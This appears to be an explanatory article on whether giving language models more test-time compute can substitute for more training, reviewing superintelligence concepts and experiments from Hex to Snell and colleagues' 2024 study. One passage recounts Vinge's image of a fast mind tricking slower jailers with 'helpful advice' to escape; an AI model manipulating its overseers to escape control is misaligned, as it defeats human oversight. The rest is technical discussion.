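# Test-time compute scaling as evidence on whether thinking longer substitutes for being smarter

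## The question and how a language model is given more time to think

Test-time compute is the computation a trained language model uses to answer one question, while training compute is the computation used to make the model. Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by increasing training compute, building bigger models and training them on more text. Late that year, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, a language model trained to write a long chain of thought (intermediate reasoning) before its answer, and other developers followed. Researchers have since found cases in which a small model that thinks for a long time matches a much larger one that answers quickly. These cases are relevant to the older question of whether any mind can make up for a lack of quality with enough speed.

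The answer matters in practice because computation keeps getting cheaper. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that if recent trends hold, the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, thinking that costs $1,000 today will cost about a dollar in five years. If more thinking time can substitute for a smarter model, today's models will become much better thinkers just because people can afford to run them for longer; otherwise, someone will still have to build better models.

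### Faster minds and better minds

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called a mind that is like ours but faster "weak superhumanity". Vinge thought such a mind could be dangerous. A prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly would, over years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. But Vinge thought "strong superhumanity" would take more than speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a speeded-up dog's thinking would add up to any human insight unless someone rewired the dog's mind first. This was an intuition. Vinge didn't explain what the missing ingredient is, and conceded that it is hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like.

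The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead distinguished three kinds of superintelligence in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any present cognitive system. The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints Bostrom's example of a speed superintelligence, a copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times the biological rate, it would write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

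Speeding up a mind and adding more minds are easy to confuse because both get more thinking done in a given time. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, lists the limits of adding minds. A group helps only where the task divides into parts, communication between the parts adds overhead, and the group can't finish any single part as quickly as one fast mind could. It seems to follow that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can do, but a group can't always do what a fast mind can.

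The same guide suggests drawing, for each task, a curve of performance against each kind of improvement, but this is hard to do for quality. Ten times the speed or ten times the people is a clear idea, but nobody knows what ten times the quality would be. Training compute partly solves this problem for language models, because it can be measured and models trained with more of it generally do better. It is only a rough proxy for quality, because developers keep finding better training methods. A 2026 model can outperform a 2024 model trained with the same amount of compute, so a comparison across years mixes the effect of more compute with the effect of better methods.

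Bostrom also distinguished what a mind can do as it is from what it could do by first building a different kind of mind. A fast thinker with enough time might design a better thinker and so achieve indirectly what it couldn't do itself. The experiments on test-time compute mostly don't test this indirect route. They give a finished model more computation on a question and look at the answer.

### What a token costs

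A language model writes one token at a time, a token being roughly three quarters of an English word. Its parameters are the numbers that training has set, and N is how many of them there are. As *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so writing a token costs about 2N operations. Training costs more per token. After the forward calculation the training program has to work backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as much work again, which brings the total to 6N. For an answer of T tokens, and for training on D tokens, that gives:

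- test-time compute ≈ 2NT
- training compute ≈ 6ND

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations. An answer with 10,000 tokens of thinking takes 2 × 10¹⁴, three billion times fewer. Even a thousandfold increase in thinking about one question is therefore tiny compared with the compute used in training. The extra compute becomes substantial when millions of people ask questions every day.

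Both formulas omit the compute used to look back over the text so far, which grows with the length of that text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) includes a separate term for it. This term is small while the text is much shorter than twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network). For a width of 5,000, it becomes as large as the original term at 60,000 tokens, and a long chain of thought can be longer than that. *The State of LLM Reasoning Model Inference* (2025) gives the usual rule that a response twice as long takes twice the compute. This rule is about right for ordinary answers but underestimates the compute for very long ones, unless the model's designers have found a way to look back that takes less compute.

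Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. For these models, N should count only the active parameters, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) specifies. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger has 117 billion parameters against 21 billion, and took nine times as much compute to train. But it has only 5.1 billion active parameters against 3.6 billion, so it uses less than one and a half times as much compute per token. Total parameters, training compute and compute per token are separate measures, and a claim that a small model matched a big one can refer to any of them.

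Developers can also spend the same training compute on a large model and less text or on a small model and more text. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that when the model will make repeated attempts at each question, the best choice is a considerably smaller model, trained on considerably more text, than the standard recipe recommends. This is because the compute per token is 2N, so a model with a tenth of the active parameters can write ten tokens with the compute the larger model uses for one.

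### Ways to spend more on one question

The simplest way to give a language model more time to think is to let it write a longer chain of thought. A model passes every token through the same fixed number of layers, so it can't complete a calculation in one token if the calculation needs more dependent steps than the layers can perform. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back and continue from there. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) draws on proofs that a standard model answering in one pass can solve only problems that a shallow circuit can solve, and that a chain of thought lifts this restriction.

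In revision, the model reworks whole answers. In one version, called self-refine, the model drafts an answer, critiques it, and uses the critique to write a new one, repeating the critique and rewrite as many times as the budget allows.

In a majority vote, the model answers the question many times independently, and the most common final answer wins. If the model gets the right answer 40% of the time and its errors are spread across many different answers, the vote will settle on the right answer given enough attempts. But if it gets the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts make that wrong answer more certain to win.

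Best-of-N sampling also starts from many independent attempts, but a verifier chooses among them. A verifier is anything that judges whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker, a test suite or another model. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes the general scheme as a set of candidates plus a selection mechanism. As Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out, success then depends on two things: whether a right answer is among the candidates at all, and whether the selection finds it. The share of problems with at least one right answer among k attempts is called coverage, or pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

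1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of being correct, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one correct answer, but if each has a one-in-a-million chance, that falls to about one in ten thousand. A good verifier can pick out a rare correct answer, which a vote can't do, though a verifier that makes mistakes will also pass some wrong answers.

Tree search combines these methods. The model writes several possible next steps, a scoring rule drops the weak ones, and the model continues from those that remain. This saves the compute needed to finish bad lines of reasoning, provided the scoring rule can identify them early.

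Most of these methods eventually stop improving results, for different reasons. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) notes that independent attempts gain little on problems the model rarely solves, as the formula above suggests. The paper tests methods that build on earlier answers. Across 27 combinations of method, model and test, an average of 53.8% of runs got stuck within the first four rounds, repeating a set of similar answers that they were unlikely to leave. This does no harm when the answer is right, but the paper estimates that at least 7.7% of these traps held only wrong answers to questions the same model could get right on another run. Alternating between two different models reduced the trapping by 21.2 percentage points on average. The models tested were small or middling, and the strongest was gpt-oss-120b at medium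 effort, so the figures may not apply to the best models of late 2026.

### Which of these amount to speed

Serial thinking, in which each step builds on the last, is the closest thing to Vinge's faster mind. A person whose brain ran ten times faster could do ten hours of thinking in one. Similarly, a model with ten times the token budget (the most tokens it may use on a task) can take ten times as many steps, and how quickly it takes them hardly affects what it can work out. The comparison is imperfect because a year of work on a problem changes how a person thinks, while a model's parameters ordinarily stay the same. Whatever the model has worked out has to fit into the text it can still read.

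Majority votes and best-of-N sampling are forms of parallel thinking and look more like Bostrom's collective superintelligence. But every member is a copy of the same model, and none has access to the others' results, so the group lacks the variety of knowledge and the division of labour that make human groups useful.

Liu and colleagues argue that for some problems, more parallel thinking can't replace serial thinking. Several people can finish an easy Sudoku faster than one because many blanks can be filled in independently, but extra people don't help with a hard one, where each blank depends on others. Liu and colleagues conjecture that mathematical question answering, planning and the simulation of physical systems are, in general, like the hard puzzle. Their argument assumes that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions have no efficient parallel ones, which is widely believed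 but unproved. It also concerns worst cases. They acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most of the instances that come up in practice, or get close enough to the answer to be useful.

In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model 500 competition mathematics problems. To reach a similar score, the model needed about nine times as many tokens with majority voting as with longer serial thinking. Voting was still 1.6 times faster, because the hardware can generate many separate answers at once in little more time than it takes to generate one. The running time of a computer is therefore a different quantity from the "speed" of a speeded-up mind, and the number of tokens or operations is more informative for comparing minds. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not trained in long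 chains of thought, gained little from thinking longer and more from voting.

Zhang and colleagues list another way of scaling test-time compute, which they call internal scaling. Developers train an initial model on long reasoning, producing a new model with different parameters that determines how long it thinks. In Vinge's terms, this training rewires the mind as well as giving it more time. When a reasoning model beats its predecessor, some of the gain may therefore come from better thinking and some from more thinking, and comparing the two models isn't enough to show how much comes from each. A cleaner experiment keeps the parameters fixed and varies only how much the model thinks, for instance through an effort setting such as low, medium or high.

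### What would count as substitution

An equal-performance curve joins all the combinations of training compute and test-time compute that produce the same score on a test, such as 70%. Training compute is on the horizontal axis and test-time compute is on the vertical axis, with each step on either axis representing a factor of ten. The curve slopes downwards to the right because a better-trained model needs less thinking to reach the same score. Its steepness is the exchange rate, or how much more test-time compute makes up for a given cut in training compute.

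The trade-off between training compute and thinking may continue without limit, so that however far training compute is cut, some amount of thinking restores the score. In that case speed can replace quality, though the amount of thinking required may be very large. On one science test, Ruiloba Portilla finds that each tenfold cut in training compute takes roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more thinking to offset. At that rate, making up for a thousandfold cut would take about 16,000 times as much thinking.

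The curves may turn vertical, meaning that below a certain amount of training compute, no amount of further thinking lets a model reach the score. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* holds that the trade-off works only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude. A commenter on the forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* makes a similar point about chess. Computers could soon examine far more positions than a grandmaster does, but they lacked a sense of which positions to examine. If searching were enough, the commenter argues, the game would have been solved in the 1960s. Ruiloba Portilla's data also show plateaus, but each point averages the top-scoring models within a range of budgets. The plateaus therefore describe the best models available, and any single model might level off at a smaller or larger budget.

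With a perfect verifier and unlimited attempts, any model with a nonzero chance of solving a problem will eventually solve it. A curve that is vertical for practical purposes may therefore keep climbing, but only with more compute than anyone could ever use. It seems fair to call that a ceiling too, as long as one states how large a budget the experimenters tried.

Finally, better models may gain more from each extra token. Training and thinking would then be complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) shows how this could happen in a mathematical model simple enough to solve exactly. In that model, more training makes extra attempts reduce the error faster, up to a limit, and the best plan for a fixed budget puts more into training until that limit is reached. Experiments are needed to find out whether real language models behave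 this way, and they have to compare a weak and a strong model on tests where both have room to improve. If the strong model already scores 95%, it can gain at most five points, so the weak model will seem to benefit more from thinking.

The sections below compare each case with these three patterns. A single experiment can fit more than one, since extra thinking may make up for a weak model's lesser training over some range, while the model still gains less per token than a strong one and eventually stops improving.

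## How much thinking replaces how much training

### A first measurement on a board game

Three years before the first reasoning model, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much thinking could replace how much training in programs that play Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. A bigger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to nine by nine, which gives a fixed standard for rating other players.

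Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself. The network suggests moves for a position, and a tree search follows these suggestions several moves ahead and usually finds a better move. Training then adjusts the network to suggest that better move without the search. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots from different points in training and rated them by having them play one another. A finished network can play with any amount of search, so Jones could also vary test-time compute, from a search of one position (in effect the network's first suggestion) to a search of 512.

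On the nine-by-nine board, ten times as much training compute cut the test-time compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15 (about 1.2 orders of magnitude). The savings stopped once the search was down to a single position, because there was no search left to cut.

This surprised Jones, who had expected the same improvement to take much less compute at test time than in training. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network's moves in every position it might meet. But the network keeps what it has learned, and the search has to start again at the next move. Snell (2026) makes a similar point about language models in *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*. Snell concludes that test-time compute isn't quite comparable one-to-one with training compute, because it makes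 the user wait and because the model works out each question separately, repeating work across related ones.

Jones also plotted the strength of individual snapshots against search size. Each followed an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. These curves are compatible with a steady exchange rate because the rate describes the best choice among many networks. Reaching the same strength with less training means switching to a different snapshot and letting it search more, and each snapshot is useful only over the range where search still helps it. So the rate doesn't mean that a single network could keep making up for missing training by searching longer. Even if the rate held for one network from one position to 512, the extra search would match only about a 200-fold increase in training compute.

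The plateaus are limits only within the budgets Jones tried. Hex has finitely many positions, so a search large enough to examine all of them would play perfectly even with a bad network.

In Hex, over the range where compute helped, a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Jones points out that a simple lottery gives the same odds: each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins. If Hex worked this way, a better-trained network would just be one with more strategies to choose from. Jones says that, on the evidence so far, the match could be a coincidence.

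### The 2023 survey of techniques

Hex programs know the rules exactly and can always tell who has won, which isn't true of most questions people ask a language model. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, looked at a wider set of techniques. For each one they estimated how far a developer could go in trading one kind of compute for the other. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reprints their figures, which are in orders of magnitude:

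| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in test-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more training text | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Tree search in games | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pruning (removing parameters that matter little) | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated attempts, answers cheap to check | 3 | 6 |
| Repeated attempts, answers expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 |
| Chain of thought | no estimate | no estimate |

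Their rule of thumb is that each technique saves about one order of magnitude of compute in either training or inference, in exchange for somewhat more than one in the other. Combining techniques extends the range to two or three orders of magnitude, but the gains don't fully add up. For example, pruning a model and training a smaller one on more text both reduce the number of parameters, so a developer who has done one has less to gain from the other.

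Repeated attempts can replace the most training when a verifier can check answers with little compute. A million times more attempts can then make up for a thousandfold cut in training. This requires two orders of magnitude more thinking for each order of magnitude less training, which is a worse rate than elsewhere in the table.

The survey has no figure for chain of thought because in 2023 a user either asked a model to reason step by step or didn't, which left no range of settings to measure. The estimates for repeated attempts concern parallel thinking, while the big change since then has been in serial thinking. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord nevertheless applies the rate to reasoning models, counting each order of magnitude of thinking as roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude of training.

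Epoch AI also works out what such a rate implies for a developer's spending. Suppose a company spends 1 unit of compute on training a model and 100 units on running it for all its users. If one order of training replaces one order of thinking, the company could spend 10 on each and provide the same quality for 20 units instead of 101. More generally, let one order of training replace *r* orders of thinking, and let T and I be the amounts spent on training and on running the model. Cutting training by *t* orders then changes the total to

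T × 10⁻ᵗ + I × 10ʳᵗ

If the original split already minimized this total, the minimum is at *t* = 0, which requires T = *r*I. Training should therefore take a share *r*/(1 + *r*) of the total, which is 50% for a rate of 1, 55% for Jones's 1.2 and 58% for 1.4. The exact rate hardly affects the best split, but it matters a great deal for replacing several orders of magnitude of training, because any error in the rate compounds with each order.

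### Public test scores in 2026

Ruiloba Portilla asked whether developers could get around legal limits on training compute by having models think longer. The scores and token counts come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, and the estimates of training compute come from Epoch AI. The tests cover graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics, very hard questions (Humanity's Last Exam), and reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models by training compute and by tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

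The equal-performance curves are roughly L-shaped, because near one end more thinking no longer raises the score, and near the other more training does little without more thinking. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. On the long-document test, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations needed about ten times as many tokens to match those trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵.

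In every half-year of releases, scores plateau as models use more tokens. Newer models score higher for the same number of tokens, and on most of the tests the number of tokens at which scores peak has grown. But in most periods the model that used the most tokens didn't have the best score, and the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens shows no consistent trend over time. There is no sign that the plateaus are about to disappear.

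The most quoted number comes from GPQA Diamond, where models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, and models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The post gives this as a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is about 14, which is 1.2 orders. The corrected figure is almost the same as Jones's for Hex. If the corrected rate held, a thousandfold cut in training would require about 3,000 times as much thinking, compared with 16,000 times at a rate of 1.4.

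The agreement with Hex may be partly luck, because the measurement is rough. Each training band is half an order of magnitude wide, so the gap in training compute between the two groups could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 times. That uncertainty alone would allow a rate anywhere from below 1 to above 2. The training compute for most closed models is also an outside estimate, which adds more error.

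Counting tokens also exaggerates the difference in compute if the better-trained models are larger. Under the standard recipe, a model with ten times the training compute has about three times as many parameters, so it uses about three times as much compute per token. A 14-fold difference in tokens would then be only about a 4.5-fold difference in compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. The figure depends on how many active parameters each model has, which many developers don't publish.

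### Why pooled scores can't isolate the cause

Ruiloba Portilla's curves don't follow a single model as it thinks for longer. They join up different models, which differ in many other ways.

One of these is the release date. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also hosted Ruiloba Portilla's project, estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about 60-fold a year, or tenfold in just under seven months. If the models in the lower GPQA band came out seven months later than those in the higher band, better training methods could explain how they caught up, and the extra tokens might have contributed nothing.

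The estimate of 60 times a year has the same problem in reverse, so each analysis depends on the other's result. In the forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a reader objected that later models are more likely to have had reasoning training. The author accepted that the newer models' extra thinking might be replacing training compute, in which case some of the apparent progress in methods comes from more thinking.

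Reasoning training could also account for the whole gap. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that the first reasoning models gained about as much on GPQA and two mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute. The GPQA comparison seems to mix reasoning models with ordinary ones. Its token counts are totals for the whole 198-question test, so if the testers asked each question once, the better-trained models used about 560 tokens per question, which is too few for long thinking, and the others used about 8,000.

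Averaging the ten best scores also distorts the results, because the ten best of a hundred models will usually beat the ten best of a dozen, even if the two groups are equally good overall. A plateau or dip at high token counts could therefore appear just because few models in the data used that many tokens.

A typical benchmark result is one score for one model at one budget, so more data of the same kind wouldn't solve these problems. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown proposed evaluating each model with a curve of performance against compute. Researchers could use such curves to separate the effect of longer thinking from the differences between models. Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released on the same day, comes closer to this than a typical benchmark result does.

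Researchers can also train their own models, which lets them control how the models differ. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* does this with small chess models, varying the model size, the amount of pretraining (learning to predict moves from human games) and the amount of reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model for solving puzzles. Models with more pretraining improved faster under reinforcement learning. Because the training method was otherwise the same, the difference can't come from a newer method or a later release date.

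The chess experiment also suggests that different kinds of training replace different amounts of thinking. Reinforcement learning greatly increased the share of puzzles that a model solved in one attempt. For the larger models, though, it hardly changed the share they solved at least once in 16 attempts, while more pretraining often raised that share. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning therefore came on puzzles that the model could already solve within several attempts, given a way to pick out the right answer. But on some hard puzzles, reinforcement learning also brought out correct moves that the model had almost never played before. A single figure for training compute therefore combines training that reduces the number of attempts a model needs with training that lets it solve new problems.

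### Planning for many attempts

So far the question has been what to do with models that already exist. A developer who knows in advance that a model will make many attempts at each question can train it differently from the start. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* works out how. It models the error on a task as

E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + G/kᵍ

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts. E is the error that remains however large these become, and the other letters are constants estimated from experiments. The training budget fixes 6ND, and the test-time budget fixes 2Nk. A smaller N increases the second term but allows more training tokens and more attempts, which reduces the last two terms. The standard recipe of about 20 training tokens per parameter is based on only the first three terms, so it favours a larger model.

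The researchers fitted this formula to 106 small models, including 21 trained on far more text than the recipe recommends. They then compared models that had used the same training compute, giving each as many attempts as a fixed test-time budget allowed. A model with 37 million parameters got about 27 attempts, while one with 901 million got only one. The smaller, longer-trained models did better on all eight tasks. On a set of simple reasoning questions, the 37-million-parameter model solved 57.9%, while the best model trained by the standard recipe, which had 901 million parameters, solved 18.4%. A model needs only about a 3% chance of success per attempt to reach 57.9% in 27 attempts, so the small model could have been much less accurate than the large one on any single attempt. The advantage remained after further training on the three tasks they tested. On one set of science questions,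 further training raised the smaller model's score from 1.2% to 66.8% and the larger model's from 0.22% to 57.6%.

This substitution differs from the one Jones measured because the small model had as much training compute as the large one. The result shows that, for the same training compute, a developer has some choice between a model that is better on one try and a faster one that is better over many. It doesn't show that an existing small model can catch up with a larger one that had much more training.

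The experiment also favoured repeated attempts by scoring coverage, which counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, so nothing had to pick out the right answer. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were kept simple to match, yet scores were sometimes close to zero. On another set of science questions, the small model won by 0.14% to 0.07%.

Developers had reasons to train small models on more text even before they planned for repeated attempts. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times the standard recipe. The extra training happens once, but a smaller model saves compute on every token it writes, so the number of tokens needed to break even is the extra training compute divided by the compute saved per token. A model trained on the standard recipe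 with 10²⁴ operations would have about 91 billion parameters. On Villalobos and Atkinson's figures, a model a fifth of the size could match it with 16 times as much training compute. The smaller model would save compute overall after writing about 100 trillion tokens. A popular commercial model might write that many, but a model built to solve a few hard problems won't.

These calculations count arithmetic and leave out memory. To write each new token, a chip has to fetch a stored record of all the earlier ones, and in a long answer this can take longer than the arithmetic. Small models are at a disadvantage because their records are large for their size. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Qwen3-0.6B, which takes up 1.2 gigabytes but needs 3.5 gigabytes to store the record of 32,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B has about 50 times as many parameters, but its record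 takes only 8 gigabytes.

When Sadhukhan and colleagues included the work of looking back at earlier text, much of the advantage of small models disappeared. On competition mathematics, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used resources better than the 4- and 8-billion ones, even for scores below 40%. Up to about that size, switching to a larger model was a better use of resources than adding more thinking or more attempts. In a second model family, the threshold was 7 billion parameters. Small models' disadvantage isn't fixed, since a design that looks back at only part of the earlier text reduces this work. The models in the overtraining experiment gave short answers, which leave little text to look back at, so their advantage may be real but not carry over to a small model that has to write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers.

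## The 2024 experiment that matched a small model against one 14 times larger

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison than pooled test scores allow. They compared a small language model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters. They calculated how much compute the small model saved by being smaller, then let it use all of that compute for thinking.

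### The model and the problems

The small model was PaLM 2-S*, a Google model also known as Codey. The test was 500 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition mathematics, with another 12,000 problems available for training. PaLM 2-S* could solve some of these problems but far from all of them, which left room to measure improvement. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics because they expected thinking to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the hard part is drawing conclusions from it.

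To measure difficulty, the researchers had the model answer every problem 2,048 times, then sorted the problems into five levels of about 100 each, from those it solved most often (level 1) to those it solved least often (level 5). These levels predicted the benefit of extra thinking better than MATH's own difficulty labels. A model in real use has no answer key, so the researchers also sorted the problems by a verifier's average score and found similar trends.

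### Searching with a verifier that scores each step

The first way to use compute was a search guided by a process reward model, a verifier that scores each step of a solution. Snell and colleagues trained theirs without human labels. They took a partial solution, had the small model finish it 16 times, and counted how many attempts reached the right answer. If 12 did, they trained the verifier to score that step 0.75. A score therefore estimates how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that point.

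The experiment compared three kinds of search. Its version of best-of-N sampling adds up the verifier's scores for solutions that share a final answer, and picks the answer with the highest total. In one version of beam search, a form of tree search, the model writes a set of first steps, the verifier keeps the best quarter, and the model writes four continuations of each. The selection and continuation then repeat until the solutions are finished. In lookahead search, the model writes up to three further steps before the verifier judges the current one, which takes up to four times as much compute.

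Beam search did best when the compute budget was small. With larger budgets it often did worse than best-of-N, and lookahead search generally did worst for the compute it used. This is probably because the verifier makes mistakes, and a more powerful search finds more of the solutions it wrongly scores highly. Some high-scoring solutions were padded with repetitive steps, while others were only one or two steps long.

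The effect depended on difficulty. On levels 1 and 2, a bigger budget made beam search's results worse. On levels 3 and 4, beam search consistently beat best-of-N, because the model rarely reached a right answer without guidance. On level 5, no method made much progress.

### Revising answers

The second way was to have the model revise its own answers. Language models of the time were bad at this when simply asked to do it, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S* to do it. They sampled 64 independent answers to each training problem and built sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. They chose the last wrong answer to resemble the text of the right one. This similarity was meant to teach the model to find and fix mistakes rather than ignore the earlier attempts and start again.

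The fine-tuned model kept improving well past the four revisions it was trained on, but it also turned about 38% of its right answers back into wrong ones. So a verifier or a majority vote had to choose among all the answers in the chain.

With a budget of 64 answers, a model can produce one chain of 64 revisions, 64 separate answers, or a mixture such as eight chains of eight. A single long chain worked best on easy problems. Snell and colleagues suggest that the first attempt at an easy problem is usually on the right track and only needs correcting. On a hard problem the whole approach may be wrong, and a revision tends to stay close to earlier attempts. A mixture did best on hard problems, since starting several chains gives the model a chance to find a different approach.

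Choosing the best mixture for each difficulty level matched the accuracy of best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example with 64 answers where best-of-N needed 256. For search, the best choice at each level with 16 answers nearly matched best-of-N with 64. The researchers chose the method on one half of the problems and measured it on the other, so the saving doesn't come from fitting the choice to the test problems.

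The saving excludes the computation needed to find out how hard each problem is. That took 2,048 answers per problem, more than ten times the 192 answers saved. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this and say they left it out for simplicity. They suggest training a model to predict difficulty from the question alone, but didn't test whether its predictions would be good enough to keep the saving.

### Matching the budgets

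To compare the small model with the large one, Snell and colleagues had to work out how much thinking the small one could afford. Suppose it has N parameters, learns from D tokens of text, and would write A tokens over its lifetime if it answered every question once. Training takes about 6ND operations and answering takes about 2NA. A model M times larger, trained on the same text, needs M times as much for both. If the small model has the same total budget, it can multiply its answering compute by a factor k:

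6ND + k × 2NA = M × (6ND + 2NA)

Writing R for A/D, the ratio of answer tokens to training tokens, and solving for k gives

k = M + 3(M − 1)/R

The first term is there because each token costs the small model M times less. The second is the compute saved in training, spread over everything the model will ever write. For M = 14, the three values of R in the experiment give:

| R | Calculation | Answering compute the small model can afford |
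|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 14 + 39/0.16 | about 258 times |
| 0.79 | 14 + 39/0.79 | about 63 times |
| 22 | 14 + 39/22 | about 16 times |

For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, these ratios correspond to 1.6 trillion, 7.9 trillion and 220 trillion tokens of answers. Snell and colleagues explain in lecture slides that extra thinking takes a lot of compute for a model that serves many users and little for one that answers few questions. A popular chatbot would have a high R, while a model that writes solutions only for its own further training would have a low one. The small model can have at least 14 times as much compute for answering, however heavily people use it, and this multiple grows without limit as use falls towards zero.

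R is therefore independent of how good either model is. The small model can win at low R and lose at high R on the same problem, because it gets enough compute for 258 attempts in the first case and 16 in the second.

### Who won

The small model generally won on easy and medium problems, or when R was low. The large model generally won on the hardest problems, or when R was high. A revised version of the paper, Snell, Lee and colleagues' *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Parameters* (2025), gives figures for how much more or less accurate the small model was, relative to the large one:

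| Problems and use | Small model with revision | Small model with search |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, low R | +21.6% | +19.1% |
| Medium, middle R | +3.5% | −35.6% |
| Hard, high R | −37.2% | −52.9% |

Revision did much better than search in the middle row, so the claim that a small model can match a large one on medium problems depends mostly on revision, or on a low R.

Snell and colleagues concluded that test-time and pretraining compute "are not 1-to-1 'exchangeable'", because more thinking made up for smaller size only on problems within the small model's reach. On level 5 problems, the small model's accuracy hardly rose, even with about 256 times the compute of a single answer. With model size on the horizontal axis and test-time compute on the vertical axis, an equal-performance curve for those problems would be close to vertical over the range they tried, while the curve for easy problems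 would slope.

Some of this pattern comes from sorting the problems by the small model's success rate. Level 1 contains the problems that PaLM 2-S* gets right most often, and level 5 those it gets wrong most often. Even if the two models were equally good overall but had different strengths, the small one would look relatively strong on level 1 and weak on level 5. Sorting by the large model's success rate would have shown how much this matters.

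### What favoured the small model

The large model answered each question once, always choosing the most likely next token, with no revision or search. This was fair under the rules of the comparison, since training the model and running it once used up the compute budget. But those rules allowed only two ways to use the budget: a small model that thinks a lot or a large one that doesn't. At R = 0.16, the same budget would also be enough to train a model seven times the size of the small one and have it answer each question about 21 times. A combination like this might have beaten both.

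The comparison is therefore useful to a developer deciding how to allocate a fixed compute budget. It is weaker evidence on whether a small model with time to think is as capable as a large one, because the large model might also have improved with more time. Later experiments gave both models extra time to think.

Snell and colleagues assumed that a developer would use all the extra training compute for more parameters and none for more text. Under the standard recipe, a developer with 14 times the compute would use about 3.7 times as many parameters and 3.7 times as much text. That model would probably be better than the large model in the experiment, and it would use about a quarter as much compute per token.

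The small model was also trained to revise answers and score steps, using the 12,000 MATH training problems, which closely resemble the test. The large model had no such training. This fine-tuning took negligible compute compared with pretraining, but it affected the results. When Snell and colleagues replaced the verifier with a plain majority vote over the original model's answers, the small model generally lost. When they took a majority vote over the revision model's answers instead, it could again beat the large model on easy and medium problems. So part of the apparent gain from thinking longer comes from training the model to use the extra time.

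The verifier didn't have to be very good, though. The small model could still beat the larger one on easy and medium problems at low R even when Snell and colleagues reversed a random 20% of the verifier's scores.

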